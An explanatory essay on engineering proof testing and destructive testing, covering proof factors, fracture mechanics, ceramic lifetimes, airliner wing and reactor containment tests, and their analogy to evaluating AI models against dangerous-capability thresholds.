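# Proof testing and destructive testing when the failure point must not be reached

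## Two ways to test strength, and the question for AI

Engineers use proof testing and destructive testing to establish that a structure is strong enough for its work. In a proof test, they load the actual item above the greatest load they expect in use, but below the load they expect to break it, and check that it survives. In a destructive test, they load a specimen until it fails and record the load at failure. *Significant Issues in Proof Testing*, a review written for NASA by Chell, McClung and colleagues (1994), lists bridges, storage tanks, pipelines, aircraft and nuclear reactor vessels among proof-tested structures.

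Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related choice. They want to know how far an AI model is from being able to help cause a catastrophe, and they would prefer to find out without building a model that can. The engineers' terms help to state this problem precisely.

### One vessel and its sister

A steel pressure vessel's *service load* is the greatest load its owner expects it to meet in use. If the vessel will hold gas at up to 100 bar, about a hundred times atmospheric pressure, its service load is 100 bar, even if it normally runs at 80. Under NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), engineers calculate this load for a pressurised item from the highest temperature, the highest pressure that its regulator and relief valve will let through, and momentary surges. For crewed craft, they also assume any two credible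 failures that could raise the pressure.

The *failure point* of the vessel, also called its strength, is the load at which it breaks, leaks or collapses. Leaks count as failure because a small propellant leak in a rocket engine can be as destructive as a burst. Chell and colleagues therefore count a crack that goes through the wall during a test as a failure, even if it then stops growing.

For the proof test, the owner fills the vessel with water, which releases far less energy than compressed gas if the wall gives way. A pump raises the pressure to 125 bar and holds it there, and inspectors then look for leaks and cracks. The proof load divided by the service load is the *proof factor*, here 1.25. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2008) set that as the minimum for pressure vessels, but has since revised its rules. The European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014)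 would generally require a factor of at least 1.43, or 143 bar for this vessel, while NASA asks for only 1.05 on metal propellant tanks.

If the vessel passes, the owner knows that the vessel going into service had a failure point above 125 bar on the day of the test. This rules out, for example, a weld so bad that it would have opened at 110 bar. ECSS (2025) similarly gives the purpose of a proof test as evidence of sound workmanship and material. It adds that the test can also be used, with a fracture calculation, to set a limit on the size of any cracks in the item. The owner still does not know whether the vessel would have burst at 126 bar or at 300.

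A burst test measures the failure point, but on a different vessel. The maker takes a sister vessel built from the same drawings and steel by the same welders, and technicians raise the pressure until the wall tears. Suppose the service load is 100 bar and the sister tears at 180 bar. Its *margin*, the distance between the service load and the failure point, is then 80 bar. The failure point is 1.8 times the service load, and the maker can compare that ratio with the *factor of safety*, the ratio that the design must reach. In 2008, ECSS required a factor of at least 1.5 for a pressure vessel, so the design needed a failure point of at least 150 bar, which the sister exceeded.

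NASA uses the phrase "margin of safety" for something narrower, namely what remains after the required factor has taken its share:

margin of safety = allowable load ÷ (service load × factor of safety) − 1

With an allowable load of 180 bar, the margin is 180 ÷ (100 × 1.5) − 1, or 0.2. The same vessel may be listed with a margin of 0.2 in a NASA document and 80 bar elsewhere.

A design needs to be stronger than its expected load because both the load and the strength are uncertain. *Factors of safety*, an engineer's blog post (Dr. Drang, 2025), gives the example of a one-inch wire rope that breaks at 103,400 pounds and carries 20,000 pounds, a ratio of about 5.2. Nobody knows the heaviest load the rope will ever meet, the steel varies from batch to batch, and ropes wear, so some writers call this ratio a "factor of ignorance". Dr. Drang also points out that most items can fail in several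 ways, each with its own ratio. A beam, for example, can bend permanently, buckle sideways or tear at its bolts. A proof test covers only the kinds of load that the testers apply. ECSS warns that a proof test with internal pressure alone can be inadequate for hardware that also carries large loads from other sources.

Neither test can replace the other. Suppose a sister vessel bursts at 180 bar, but the vessel in service has a poor weld that will open at 110. The owner believes the margin is 80 bar, but it is only 10. A proof test at 125 bar would reveal the weld, but bursting more sister vessels would not. In a second case, the design itself is weak, and every vessel made to it bursts at 130 bar. Each one passes its proof test, so the owner never learns that the design falls short of the required 150 bar, which a single burst test would have shown.

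Bursting one specimen may not show how strong others of the same type are. The British safety regulator HSE burst several air compressors that worked at about 10 bar on average, and the lowest burst pressure was six times that. HSE found no immediate hazard, but it had tested only one unit of each type and declined to conclude that any unit was representative of its type.

### Which item to load

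Engineers therefore have to decide what to test as well as how much load to apply. They can test every unit they build, test the design on a specimen set aside for testing, or test the design on the unit that will go into service. Space engineers have a name for each approach. The loads in the table are the minimums that NASA sets for metal structures.

| Test | What the engineers load | Test load ÷ service load | What a pass establishes |
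|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance or proof test | Each unit built | 1.05 (propellant tanks and solid rocket motor cases) | This unit has no gross defect of material or workmanship |
| Prototype test | A separate specimen that will never fly | 1.4 | The design carries the full load that the factor of safety demands |
| Protoflight test | The unit that will fly | 1.2 | This unit carries more than its service load |

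For launch vehicles and crewed craft, NASA's standard practice is the prototype test. For spacecraft and scientific payloads, NASA also accepts the protoflight test, a term that ECSS (2019) likewise uses for a test on flight hardware. This saves the cost of a second article, but the structure must be stronger. Because the test must not damage hardware that will fly, the structure must resist permanent bending at 1.25 times the service load, compared with 1.0 for a prototype-tested design. The test also stops at 1.2 times the service load, so engineers rely on calculation to show that the design can carry the required 1.4. NASA acknowledges that under this approach "structural margins are not directly verified by test".

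A specimen set aside for testing need not break, either. NASA's prototype test ends once the article has carried its required load. The 2008 ECSS rules had the maker of a metal vessel hold a specimen at the design burst pressure, 150 bar in the example, before bursting it, but let the customer waive the burst. In that case, the maker had shown that the strength exceeded 150 bar without measuring it. Such a test is closer in logic to a heavy proof test than to a burst test, except that no one needs the specimen afterwards.

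### When nobody may reach the failure point

Testing a vessel's strength by bursting its sister is reasonable because a sister vessel exists and the burst stays inside the test cell. The test would be hard to defend if either condition were missing.

The first condition fails when the item is unique. As Dr. Drang remarks, builders do not usually build a prototype and destroy it before building the real one. They can instead test a *surrogate*, a specimen, scale model or simulated setting that stands in for the real thing, as the sister vessel did. A surrogate is useful only to the extent that it resembles the original. *UFC 4-390-01*, a set of United States design criteria, permits destructive tests on full-size or reduced models to check a calculated failure pressure, but calls for a model large enough to reproduce the shape, material, manufacturing tolerances and locked-in stresses of the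 real vessel.

The same criteria let the builder avoid breaking anything by instead pressurising the actual vessel, in some cases to 1.5 times its maximum operating pressure. The calculated failure pressure must be far enough above the test pressure that the test will do no damage. So there is an official precedent for accepting a survived load in place of a measured failure. The approach looks circular, because the builder needs a trustworthy calculation of the failure point to safely run the test that is supposed to support that calculation.

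The second condition is not met when nobody can contain or undo the failure. Chell and colleagues cite a disc that broke up during an overspeed test at the Hinkley Point A power station in England, and they note that proof tests in high-pressure hydrogen may be impractical because the gas can explode. Testing a spare does not help, since it does the same damage when it breaks. Testers have to use a surrogate that fails harmlessly or stop the test early.

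EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines a *Proof Pressure test* for equipment whose required wall thickness is in doubt. Testers raise the water pressure gradually and stop at the target, or sooner if any part begins to yield (deform permanently) by a significant amount. This yielding can serve as a *precursor*, a measurable change that appears before failure and lets engineers estimate how far off failure is.

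### Evaluations, thresholds and elicitation

The AI models discussed here are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text. They can converse, write software and, with suitable tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. In an *evaluation*, evaluators give a model tasks and score the results. Some evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, or operating for long periods without human control.

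A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator judges that severe harm becomes possible. To test for it, a developer usually has to translate it into a score on particular evaluations. That score depends on the testers as well as the model. The same model may fail a task when given a bare instruction but succeed with better prompts, software tools, more computing time or some further training on similar tasks. The effort to get a model's best performance is called *elicitation*. If the elicitation is poor, a low score may be a poor measure of what the model can do.

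METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do unaided, has published a collection of resources for this work. It includes tasks of varying difficulty, guidance on approximating the full potential of an AI agent (a model set up to act by itself), and a short report on research that could inform the "safety margin" to add for later improvements in the agent's abilities. The engineers' phrase is thus already used in the field, though METR called its example procedure an early working draft and expected to find many mistakes in it.

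The question for AI is whether developers can rely on tests below a dangerous capability threshold, together with a safety factor, instead of finding the threshold by crossing it. A developer using this approach would test each new model with strong elicitation, estimate how far the result falls short of the threshold, and halt or add safeguards once the gap narrowed to a set margin. The alternative is to keep building more capable models until one has the dangerous capability. The developer would then know where the threshold was, as a manufacturer learns a vessel's strength by bursting it.

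Some differences between an AI model and a vessel make destructive testing easier, and others make it harder. A developer can copy a model exactly, which gives a closer match than any sister vessel a welder could make. But there may be nowhere safe to break the copy, because if a dangerous model is stolen or released, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. AI testers therefore more often substitute the setting than the model, using an imitation of the world in which a harmful act has no victims. A model that passes a capability threshold has not yet harmed anyone, whereas a vessel at its failure point has already failed. People set that threshold by judging when harm becomes possible, and they can set it wrongly. Crossing it inside a laboratory would resemble a vessel bursting inside a test cell, as long as the laboratory remained secure.

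A proof load is higher than the service load, a feature that is easy to overlook when applying the idea to AI. The vessel held 125 bar, so its owner trusts it at 100. If the owner had stopped at 80 bar, trusting it at 100 would have meant inferring from a lighter load to a heavier one, and no inspector would have accepted that. ECSS does call for limiting the first runs of a hazardous pressure system to half its normal operating pressure until the operators know how it behaves, but those runs are a precaution and do not count as evidence of strength.

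The vessel's service load is 100 bar, its proof load is 125 and its failure point is 180. The proof test can be trusted because its load lies between the other two. Saying that an AI test stays below a dangerous threshold gives only its upper limit. The test might push the model harder than its users ever will, or less hard, and evaluators have to establish separately which it does. If it doesn't push harder than users do, a pass is closer to the cautious run at half pressure.

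## What surviving a proof load establishes

The owner of the vessel that held 125 bar in its test also needs to know that it will hold 100 bar in five years, after its cracks have grown and some have perhaps reached poorer steel. According to Chell and colleagues, engineers had no quantitative way before 1959 to use a passed test to predict later performance. Fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks cause solids to break, gave them one.

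### The largest crack that could have survived

Stress is force per unit area, measured here in megapascals (MPa, each equal to 10 bar). A crack concentrates stress at its tip, and engineers express the severity of that concentration as the *stress intensity*, K:

K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress that the part would carry at that place without the crack, a is the depth of the crack, and Y is a number, often near 1, that depends on the shape of the crack and of the part. A brittle material breaks when K reaches the material's *fracture toughness*, Kc, which laboratories measure by breaking cracked specimens. Setting K equal to Kc and solving for a gives the deepest crack that the part can carry at a given stress:

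a = (1/π) × (Kc ÷ Yσ)²

Suppose that a steel part has Y = 1 and a toughness of 60 MPa√m, and that it will carry 200 MPa in service. Testers load it to 300 MPa, a proof factor of 1.5, and it survives. Any crack in it can be at most 12.7 mm deep, because a deeper one would have broken the part at 300 MPa. Chell and colleagues call this depth a₀. At 200 MPa, the part breaks only when a crack reaches 28.6 mm, which they call aₛ. Any crack in the part therefore has at least 15.9 mm still to grow, and the part's safe life is the time a crack would take to grow from a₀ to aₛ.

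With a proof factor of 1.5, the crack size that would cause failure at the service load (aₛ) is 2.25 times the largest crack that could have survived the proof load (a₀). This ratio is the square of the proof factor, so a modest overload gives a larger margin in crack size than in load.

The crack of size a₀ is hypothetical, and the part may contain no crack. Engineers assume that it contains the worst crack the test could have missed, and calculate that crack's growth from the day of the test. Real cracks have length as well as depth, so there is no single worst one. A part might just survive the same load with either a long, shallow crack or a short, deep one. Chell and colleagues describe tracing every combination of depth and length that the part would just survive, calculating how long each crack would take to grow to failure, and keeping the shortest time.

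### Why the cautious assumption reverses

The example used one value of toughness, but toughness varies within a piece of steel and even more across a weld. Chell and colleagues advise assuming a high value for the test and a low one for service, because the tip of the crack may sit in tough metal during the test and later grow into less tough metal. Cautious engineers normally assume the lowest plausible value, which is right for the service calculation because it makes aₛ small. But tough metal lets a deeper crack survive the proof load, so assuming low toughness for the test underestimates the crack that may still be in the part.

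This caution is expensive. With 70 MPa√m for the test and 50 for service, a₀ rises to 17.3 mm and aₛ falls to 19.9 mm. The room for growth shrinks from 15.9 mm to 2.6 mm, though nothing about the part or the test has changed. In general,

aₛ ÷ a₀ = (proof factor × service toughness ÷ test toughness)²

With these two values of toughness, the ratio falls to 1 at a proof factor of 1.4, or 280 MPa. Chell and colleagues call this the minimum proof load, below which the analysis cannot assure safety. At 250 MPa, the part could pass with a crack 25 mm deep, although a 19.9 mm crack would break it in service. A part that has just held 250 MPa would hold 200 MPa a minute later, because the crack tip is still in the same metal, but it may fail at 200 MPa once the crack has reached metal whose toughness the test did not check.

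Analysts often avoid the penalty by using the same toughness in both calculations. Chell and colleagues accept this if the analyst can show that the metal does not vary much along the crack's path. They also note that using a different value in each is difficult in practice, because the standard laboratory methods are designed to give safely low values of toughness, and in 1994 there were no guidelines for measuring a safely high one.

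Some steels and titanium alloys are less tough when cold, so engineers can also proof test them cold to break parts with smaller cracks. AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design* gives the example of a part with a crack at the edge of a hole. To guarantee that no crack longer than 0.05 inch (1.3 mm) remains, testers need a proof factor of 1.23 at room temperature but only 1.08 at −40 °F. Cooling does not have this benefit for aluminium and many nickel alloys because, according to the handbook, their toughness hardly changes with temperature.

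### How long the margin lasts

Converting a margin in millimetres into a margin in years requires a crack growth rate. In another of AFGROW's examples, the owner of a steel pressure vessel wants to inspect it once a year, by proof test alone. The wall is 0.4 inch (10 mm) thick and the working pressure is 2,000 psi (138 bar), applied and released five times a day. The engineers calculate backwards from failure. They take 10 mm as the failure size because a crack that gets through the wall leaves a longer opening through its full thickness, at which the stress intensity exceeds the toughness. Each pressure cycle extends the crack slightly by fatigue, and once the stress intensity is high enough, corrosion at the tip also extends it under steady load.

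On these assumptions, a crack 6.2 mm deep would take a year to grow through the wall. The engineers want a safety factor of two on life, so the test has to rule out cracks deeper than about 5.1 mm. This requires a proof pressure of roughly 3,180 psi, or 1.6 times the working pressure.

The crack grows faster as it deepens, taking 319 days to go from 4.8 to 5.7 mm but only 70 days to cover the last 1.2 mm. Most of the guaranteed life therefore passes while the crack is small, and underestimating a₀ by less than a millimetre can overstate that life by most of a year.

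Glass and many ceramics need no pressure cycles. Their cracks creep forward under a steady load, usually with the help of water, until the piece suddenly breaks. Evans and Wiederhorn (1973), in *Proof Testing of Ceramic Materials*, derived a minimum lifetime for a piece that has survived a proof test. They began from the observation that crack speed rises as a power of stress intensity:

v = AKⁿ

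A and n are constants that depend on the material and its surroundings, and n is large, between 15 and 50 for glass. Under a constant service stress σₛ, a crack that starts at stress intensity Kᵢ reaches the breaking point after a time of about

t = 2Kᵢ²⁻ⁿ ÷ [(n − 2)πAY²σₛ²]

Nobody can measure Kᵢ directly, because the cracks in ceramics are usually too small to find. The proof test puts an upper limit on it. Since the piece survived the proof stress σₚ, its stress intensity at that stress was below Kc. Stress intensity is proportional to stress, so at the service stress it must be below Kc × σₛ/σₚ. Putting that limit in place of Kᵢ gives the shortest possible life:

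t(min) = 2(σₚ/σₛ)ⁿ⁻² ÷ [(n − 2)πAY²σₛ²Kcⁿ⁻²]

The ratio of proof stress to service stress is raised to the power n − 2, so it dominates the result. For ordinary soda-lime glass in water, Evans and Wiederhorn measured n as 15. Raising the proof stress by 10% therefore multiplies the guaranteed life by 1.1¹³, or about 3.5.

They checked the prediction on ground glass specimens in water, loading each to 1.35 times its service stress and then timing how long it lasted at the service stress. In the main series they tested 50 specimens at each of two stresses. Every specimen outlived the predicted minimum. The weakest at each stress failed close to the time they had calculated for the weakest of 50, so the prediction did not hold merely because it was very pessimistic.

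Wiederhorn (1974), in *Reliability, Life Prediction and Proof Testing of Ceramics*, applied the method to glass under consideration for the space shuttle's windows. The designers wanted a window to survive a year under a stress of 4,000 psi (28 MPa), and Wiederhorn assumed wet glass as the worst case. He estimated the chance of failure at about 2 in 1,000 from the strengths of small laboratory discs alone. Reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would have meant halving the stress to 2,000 psi, or lowering it to about 700 psi once he allowed for the size of the windows, since a larger pane is more likely to contain a bad flaw. He calculated that if the windows were proof tested at 2.6 times the service stress, every surviving window would last the year at the full 4,000 psi, but about one in ten would break in the test.

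According to Wiederhorn, the chance of an earlier failure after such a test is zero. That figure depends on several conditions, most of which he sets out himself. No significant crack growth may occur during the test. The glass must stay unscratched afterwards, which is why the windows had three panes, with the vulnerable surfaces on the inside. The growth law also has to hold at crack speeds too slow to have been measured. When he fitted a different curve to the same data, the required ratio rose from 2.6 to just over 2.8, so by that curve a window tested at 2.6 would have a shorter guaranteed life than the first curve predicted. Chell and colleagues, however, say that passing a proof test does not in general guarantee a zero probability of failure in service.

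The calculation can also show that no proof test is practical. In *Application of Fracture Mechanics in Assuring Against Fatigue Failure of Ceramic Components*, Ritter, Wiederhorn and colleagues (1980) calculated the proof stress needed to ensure that alumina, a common ceramic, lasts a year at 100 MPa. It is 2.27 times the service stress at room temperature, 6.90 times at 1,000 °C and 14.91 times at 1,100 °C. No specimen could survive the proof stresses required for the two higher temperatures, so a designer would have to accept a lower service stress or a shorter life. At a service stress of 30 MPa, a proof stress of 179 MPa is enough for a year at 1,000 °C.

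### Brittle and ductile materials

Proof testing works best on brittle materials, which are also the most likely to break without warning. In a brittle material, a crack that begins to run under load continues until the part breaks, so a part that survives is usually much as it was before the test, apart from any slow crack growth of the kind seen in glass. The cracks that matter in these materials are small, and the test eliminates parts that contain them. The margin in crack size grows as the square of the proof factor.

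A ductile metal stretches and tears before it breaks, and it can tolerate large cracks. This makes it safer to use, but it also makes a proof test weaker evidence of its soundness in service. In very tough metal, a crack may cause failure only when too little sound metal remains to carry the load, which is called plastic collapse. In a simplified case, a wall fails when the stress in the metal behind the crack reaches 400 MPa. The service stress is 80 MPa and the proof stress is 100 MPa, both calculated for the uncracked wall. The wall would survive the proof test with a crack through up to 75% of its thickness, and would fail in service with a crack through 80%. The ratio of these depths, aₛ/a₀, is 1.07, whereas the same proof factor of 1.25 would give a ratio of 1.56 in a brittle part. The test has shown the owner that no crack goes more than three-quarters of the way through the wall,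 which a cheap inspection could probably have established.

Ductile tearing also makes a₀ harder to calculate. Chell and colleagues note that the metal at a crack tip yields, which makes the largest tolerable crack smaller than the simple formula predicts. For the same reason, according to AFGROW, the simple formula errs on the safe side when used for a proof test. However, *Proof-Test-Based Life Prediction of High-Toughness Pressure Vessels* describes tests on two tough-steel pipes with long through-wall cracks, in which the simple theory underestimated the size of crack that could survive the proof test. At low proof loads it therefore overestimated the fatigue life. A calculation based on plastic collapse was accurate, provided that it used a measured value for the stress at which the steel flowed. A likely explanation for the difference is that tough steel becomes harder to tear as the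 tear lengthens, so a toughness measured at the start of tearing is too low for the proof test. Two pipes are a small sample, but they show that the simple formula isn't always on the safe side.

A ductile part that has survived a proof load may fail when the same load is applied again. Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, found this when it retested parts that had already passed, and it later adopted multi-cycle proof tests. Chell and colleagues report that some parts failed on the second, third, fourth or fifth cycle, at pressures well below what they had withstood on the first. The failures generally started from undetected flaws in thin sections. All of these parts would have passed a single-cycle test, including several that the engineers judged would have been a significant risk in service.

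### Survival as evidence

The fracture calculation takes survival to mean that the part has no crack deeper than a₀. For ductile metals, and for any part whose exact toughness is unknown, this limit on crack depth is either very loose or uncertain. Chell and colleagues recommend instead estimating how much passing the test reduces the probability that the part will fail.

Suppose engineers describe their uncertainty about a part's strength with a normal distribution that has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. They describe their uncertainty about the greatest load it will meet in service with another, which has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If the two are independent, strength minus load has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.15²), or 0.335. The part fails if this difference is below zero, which is 2.98 standard deviations below the mean, so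 the probability of failure is 0.14%.

Now the testers apply a proof load of 1.25. The chance that the part breaks is the chance that its strength is below 1.25, or 0.6%. If it survives, the engineers can delete that part of the curve and scale up the rest so that the probabilities again add to one. Writing F(r) for the original probability that the strength is below r, and p for the proof load, the probability after a pass is

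[F(r) − F(p)] ÷ [1 − F(p)], for r above p

Repeating the calculation with the shortened curve gives a failure probability of 0.03%, about a fifth of the original figure. The remaining risk comes mostly from parts only a little stronger than 1.25 that meet an unusually heavy load. Surviving the test does not change the 4.8% chance that the service load will exceed 1.25.

A proof test has an advantage over a purely statistical estimate of strength. As Wiederhorn argues, engineers who rely on statistics have to know the low end of the strength distribution, where they have the fewest measurements and which shifts with every change in manufacture or handling. A proof test removes the parts in that low end, whatever its shape. But engineers still need to know how many parts were only just strong enough to pass, and how heavy the rare loads are. Chell and colleagues considered the lack of such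 data one of the main obstacles to the probabilistic approach they recommended.

Treating a structure's survival of heavy loads in ordinary use as a proof test requires care, as Straub and Der Kiureghian (2010) show in *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods*. They model a simple frame that has to withstand a sideways load, such as wind, for 20 years. Their model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked uncertain quantities in which observing one changes the probabilities of the others. The greatest load varies from year to year, and the engineers are unsure of the general level around which it varies.

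Straub and Der Kiureghian's estimate of the frame's reliability rose when they included its survival through the first five years. They then added that the load in the fifth year had reached 80 kilonewtons, when the average yearly maximum in their model was about 44, and the estimate fell slightly. Withstanding 80 kilonewtons is good evidence that the frame is strong, but a load that high is also evidence that the site is windier than the engineers had thought, and here the second effect on the estimate was larger. When they added light loads in the first four years, the estimate rose again, because the heavy year then looked more like an exception.

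A deliberate proof test avoids this problem. The testers choose the load, so its size is not evidence about future loads. By contrast, an owner who cites a severe storm that the structure survived has to ask how likely the next one is to be worse.

### Choosing the proof factor

According to Chell and colleagues, proof factors are typically between 1.1 and 1.5, and engineers generally agree that the proof load should exceed the greatest service load by at least 10%. For ceramics, which weaken under steady load, Wiederhorn reports that trial and error had led to factors of two to six. A higher factor removes more of the weak items before service, but it also breaks more items that would have served perfectly well. Using the same distributions as before, the trade looks like this for a batch of 100,000 items:

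| Proof load | Items broken in the test | Service failures per 100,000 survivors | Extra items broken per service failure avoided, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 143 | – |
| 1.10 | 135 | 82 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 621 | 29 | 9 |
| 1.40 | 2,275 | 4 | 67 |
| 1.50 | 4,779 | 0.7 | about 700 |

Raising the proof load brings quickly diminishing returns, and the best place to stop depends on what each kind of failure costs. Breaking an item whose strength exactly equals the proof load is worthwhile only if the chance that it would have met a heavier load in service, multiplied by the cost of a service failure, is greater than the cost of losing it in the test. At a proof load of 1.25 that chance is 4.8%, so a service failure must cost more than about 21 times as much as a test failure. At 1.5 the chance is 0.04%, and a service failure must cost more than 2,300 times as much.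 A manufacturer of cheap aircraft brackets might accept a proof load of 1.5, but a shipyard with one submarine hull probably would not.

These figures assume that the test leaves the survivors unharmed, which is not always true. In one of Wiederhorn's examples, cracks in soda-lime glass grow somewhat during a proof test in wet conditions at three times the service stress. About 6% of the pieces break. Among the rest, the probability of failure in service is still below 1 in 10,000, compared with 5 in 1,000 for untested glass.

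Evans and Wiederhorn add that the proof test is most useful to an owner who can tolerate very few failures. They conclude that it is no longer useful if the owner can accept more failures in service than the test itself would cause.

In some cases the engineer can use only part of the range from 1.1 to 1.5. The load has to be low enough that sound metal does not yield, but no lower than the minimum proof load, which was 1.4 times the service load for the steel part with uncertain toughness. Where testers can apply only pressure, a factor that seems adequate for a rocket engine as a whole may not overload a corner that heats suddenly at start-up.

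If no acceptable load lies above the minimum, Chell and colleagues advise using inspection methods such as ultrasound, which may find cracks much smaller than a₀. If those methods cannot find small enough cracks either, engineers have to redesign the test to allow a higher factor, or repeat it very often. Chell and colleagues report that in aerospace, the calculated life of a critical part may have to be as much as four times the interval before its next proof test.

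## What tests to destruction supply

The calculations behind a proof test use values that people measured by breaking things, such as fracture toughness and the crack speeds from which Evans and Wiederhorn calculated a minimum life for glass. A builder who proof tests a vessel but never bursts one therefore relies on other people's earlier destructive tests. Those tests show how much strength varies from one item to the next and how far the calculated failure point is from the real one.

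### From broken specimens to a lower bound

Suppose the maker of the 100-bar vessel bursts five sisters, which tear at 172, 176, 180, 184 and 188 bar. The mean is 180 bar and the standard deviation is 6.3 bar. If those two figures were exactly right for every vessel the maker will ever build, and if burst pressures followed a normal distribution, 95% of vessels would be stronger than 180 − 1.645 × 6.3, or about 170 bar. But five specimens give only a rough idea of the mean and an even rougher one of the spread, so statisticians use a larger multiplier, k:

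lower bound = mean − k × standard deviation

For five specimens, k is 4.20 and the bound is 153 bar, so the maker can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the vessels are stronger than that. If ten vessels had given the same mean and spread, k would be 2.91 and the bound 162 bar. Engineers treat tensile tests the same way. In a tensile test, a machine pulls a small bar of the material, called a coupon, until it breaks.

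A maker who tests fewer items has to build them stronger to have the same chance of passing. *Margin of Safety Calculations for Pressure Vessels* (2014), an appendix to a United States military document, gives an example in which testers burst five units and measure the maximum pressure in five more. For an 80% chance of passing, the gap between the two pressures has to be about 6.75 times the standard deviation of the estimated gap. With 20 units, 5.5 times is enough.

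A burst test gives a pressure for every specimen, but many fatigue tests show only whether a specimen survives a stress applied, say, a million times. Magazzeni, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Optimised Collection Strategies for Fatigue Strength Testing*, set out to improve the staircase method, in which the tester lowers the stress for the next specimen after a failure and raises it after a survival. If Φ(x) is the proportion of specimens weaker than stress x, a failure at x had probability Φ(x) and a survival had probability 1 − Φ(x). The mean and spread of strength that fit the results best are those that make the product of these probabilities, taken over all the specimens, as large as possible.

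Magazzeni and colleagues chose each new stress to give as much information as possible, and tested this method on a simulated material with a mean strength of 400 MPa and a standard deviation of 40 MPa. About ten specimens were enough to estimate the mean with reasonable confidence. Estimating the standard deviation took more, which is a problem for engineers because the lower bound depends heavily on it.

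It is also possible to get a lower bound without breaking anything. Suppose that a fraction R of all vessels of a certain type would survive a given load. If testers pick n vessels at random, the chance that all of them survive is Rⁿ. For R = 0.95 and n = 59, this is

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485

If fewer than 95% of the vessels could survive the load, the chance of 59 survivals in a row would be smaller still. A maker who sees 59 survivors out of 59 can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of the population would survive. With 58 the chance is 0.051, which is just too high. In general, the number of survivors needed is

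n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R), rounded up

The maker needs to test 299 vessels to show that 99% would survive, and 2,995 to show that 99.9% would. If one of the 59 fails, the maker needs to test 93 in total, with no second failure, to make the original claim.

Bursting five vessels supported the same claim at 153 bar as having 59 vessels survive that pressure. The smaller sample depends on assuming that the normal curve holds at pressures well below the lowest of the five burst pressures. The zero-failure rule does not assume a normal curve, but it does need a random sample of the vessels the maker will sell. Neither method is good at finding a rare defect. If one vessel in 200 has a bad weld, a sample of 59 will include none of the defective vessels about three times in four, so makers also proof test every unit.

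### Airliner wings

A maker usually tests one airliner to its breaking load, not 59. If that aircraft survives, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence only that at least 5% of such aircraft would survive. Certification therefore has to rest mainly on calculation and on control of manufacture, and the test checks whether the calculation is right. Mark Jenks, who ran development of Boeing's 787, told Air & Space's *Then & Now* that the basis of certification is "analysis supported by test".

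Aircraft engineers call the service load the *limit load*. According to the journalist Dominic Gates, United States rules require the structure to hold 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds. Boeing tested the second 777 off the assembly line. Boeing's *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995* describes a computer-controlled rig that applied half a million pounds of force to each wing. The wings broke at 154% of the limit load, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. Extra strength usually adds weight, so a wing that breaks just above the requirement is close to what the designers want.

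When Airbus tested the A380's wing in France in February 2006, it failed just short of the target of 150% of limit load. AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reported that the wing had carried its limit load. ATW's *Other News* (2006) reported that it ruptured as testers raised the load from 145% to 150%. AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* puts the failure at 145%, or 3.3% below the target, and between the inner and outer engines. The wing had deflected by more than 24 feet (7 metres).

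Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company EADS, told reporters that Airbus would not repeat the wing test, though it might make minor local reinforcements. "We have enough elements to prove that the wing is good," he said, according to FlightGlobal. In effect, Airbus proposed to make up the last few per cent by calculation, which it could now check against a measured failure.

A prediction of the failure load can be nearly right and still be wrong about where the structure will fail. When Boeing tested the 777X, a later version with composite wings, the structure gave way at 148% of the limit load. The Columbian's *Boeing 777X's fuselage tears open in test* reports that the aluminium skin under the fuselage buckled and ruptured just behind the wings, which did not fail.

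Boeing broke a 50-foot 787 wing box, the beam that carries the wing's load, at an undisclosed load above 150%, and Jenks told FlightGlobal that it failed where Boeing expected. But a later test of a whole airframe exposed a weakness where the wing meets the body, in an area that a Boeing manager described as a few square inches. Aerospace Testing International reports that engineers fitted reinforcements at 34 places before the aircraft passed at 150% in March 2010.

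### Reactor containments

The airliner calculations were wrong by a few per cent of the load. Calculations for nuclear containments were based on much less experience. A containment is the steel or concrete building around a reactor, and the last barrier against a radioactive release. In 1980, a study by Sandia National Laboratories for the United States nuclear regulator concluded that there was too little test data to know whether calculated failure pressures were reliable. Sandia then spent about two decades pressurising scale models until they failed. *Containment Integrity Research at Sandia National Laboratories* (Hessheimer and Dameron, 2006) describes the programme. More than 25 organisations worldwide took part, many by predicting the results beforehand.

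Calculation worked well on the simplest models, plain steel cylinders with domed tops at 1:32 scale. Analysts calculated that one with imitation hatches would fail at 0.84 MPa at the sleeve of the equipment hatch, the large opening for moving machinery in and out. It burst at 0.83 MPa, starting at that hatch.

The next model, at 1:8 scale, had working hatches, realistic stiffeners and a design pressure of 0.27 MPa. Analysts expected the sleeve of the equipment hatch to become oval until gas leaked past the seals. Before that happened, a tear started at a stiffener beside the hatch, and at 1.34 MPa the vessel blew apart and threw fragments more than 1,500 feet (460 metres). Later analysis found a severe local concentration of strain (stretching) where stiffeners met off-centre. The model had held nearly five times its design pressure, but it burst, which is far more dangerous than the leak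 the analysts had predicted.

For the last steel model, Sandia gave every team identical data on the design, materials and fabrication, and the teams worked independently. Japan's Nuclear Power Engineering Corporation (NUPEC) built the model, with a scaled design pressure of 0.78 MPa. In December 1996, the test ended at about 4.7 MPa, when a tear 190 mm long opened beside the equipment hatch and gas escaped faster than the pumps could replace it. Hessheimer and Dameron list the predictions:

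| Organisation | Predicted failure pressure (MPa) | Predicted place |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia, US | 4.5 | Thinned wall at the equipment hatch |
| Electric Boat, US | 4.7 | Thinned wall at the equipment hatch |
| Argonne National Laboratory, US | 4.9–5.5 | Curved "knuckle" near the top |
| NUPEC, Japan | 4–7.3 | Thinned wall at the equipment hatch |
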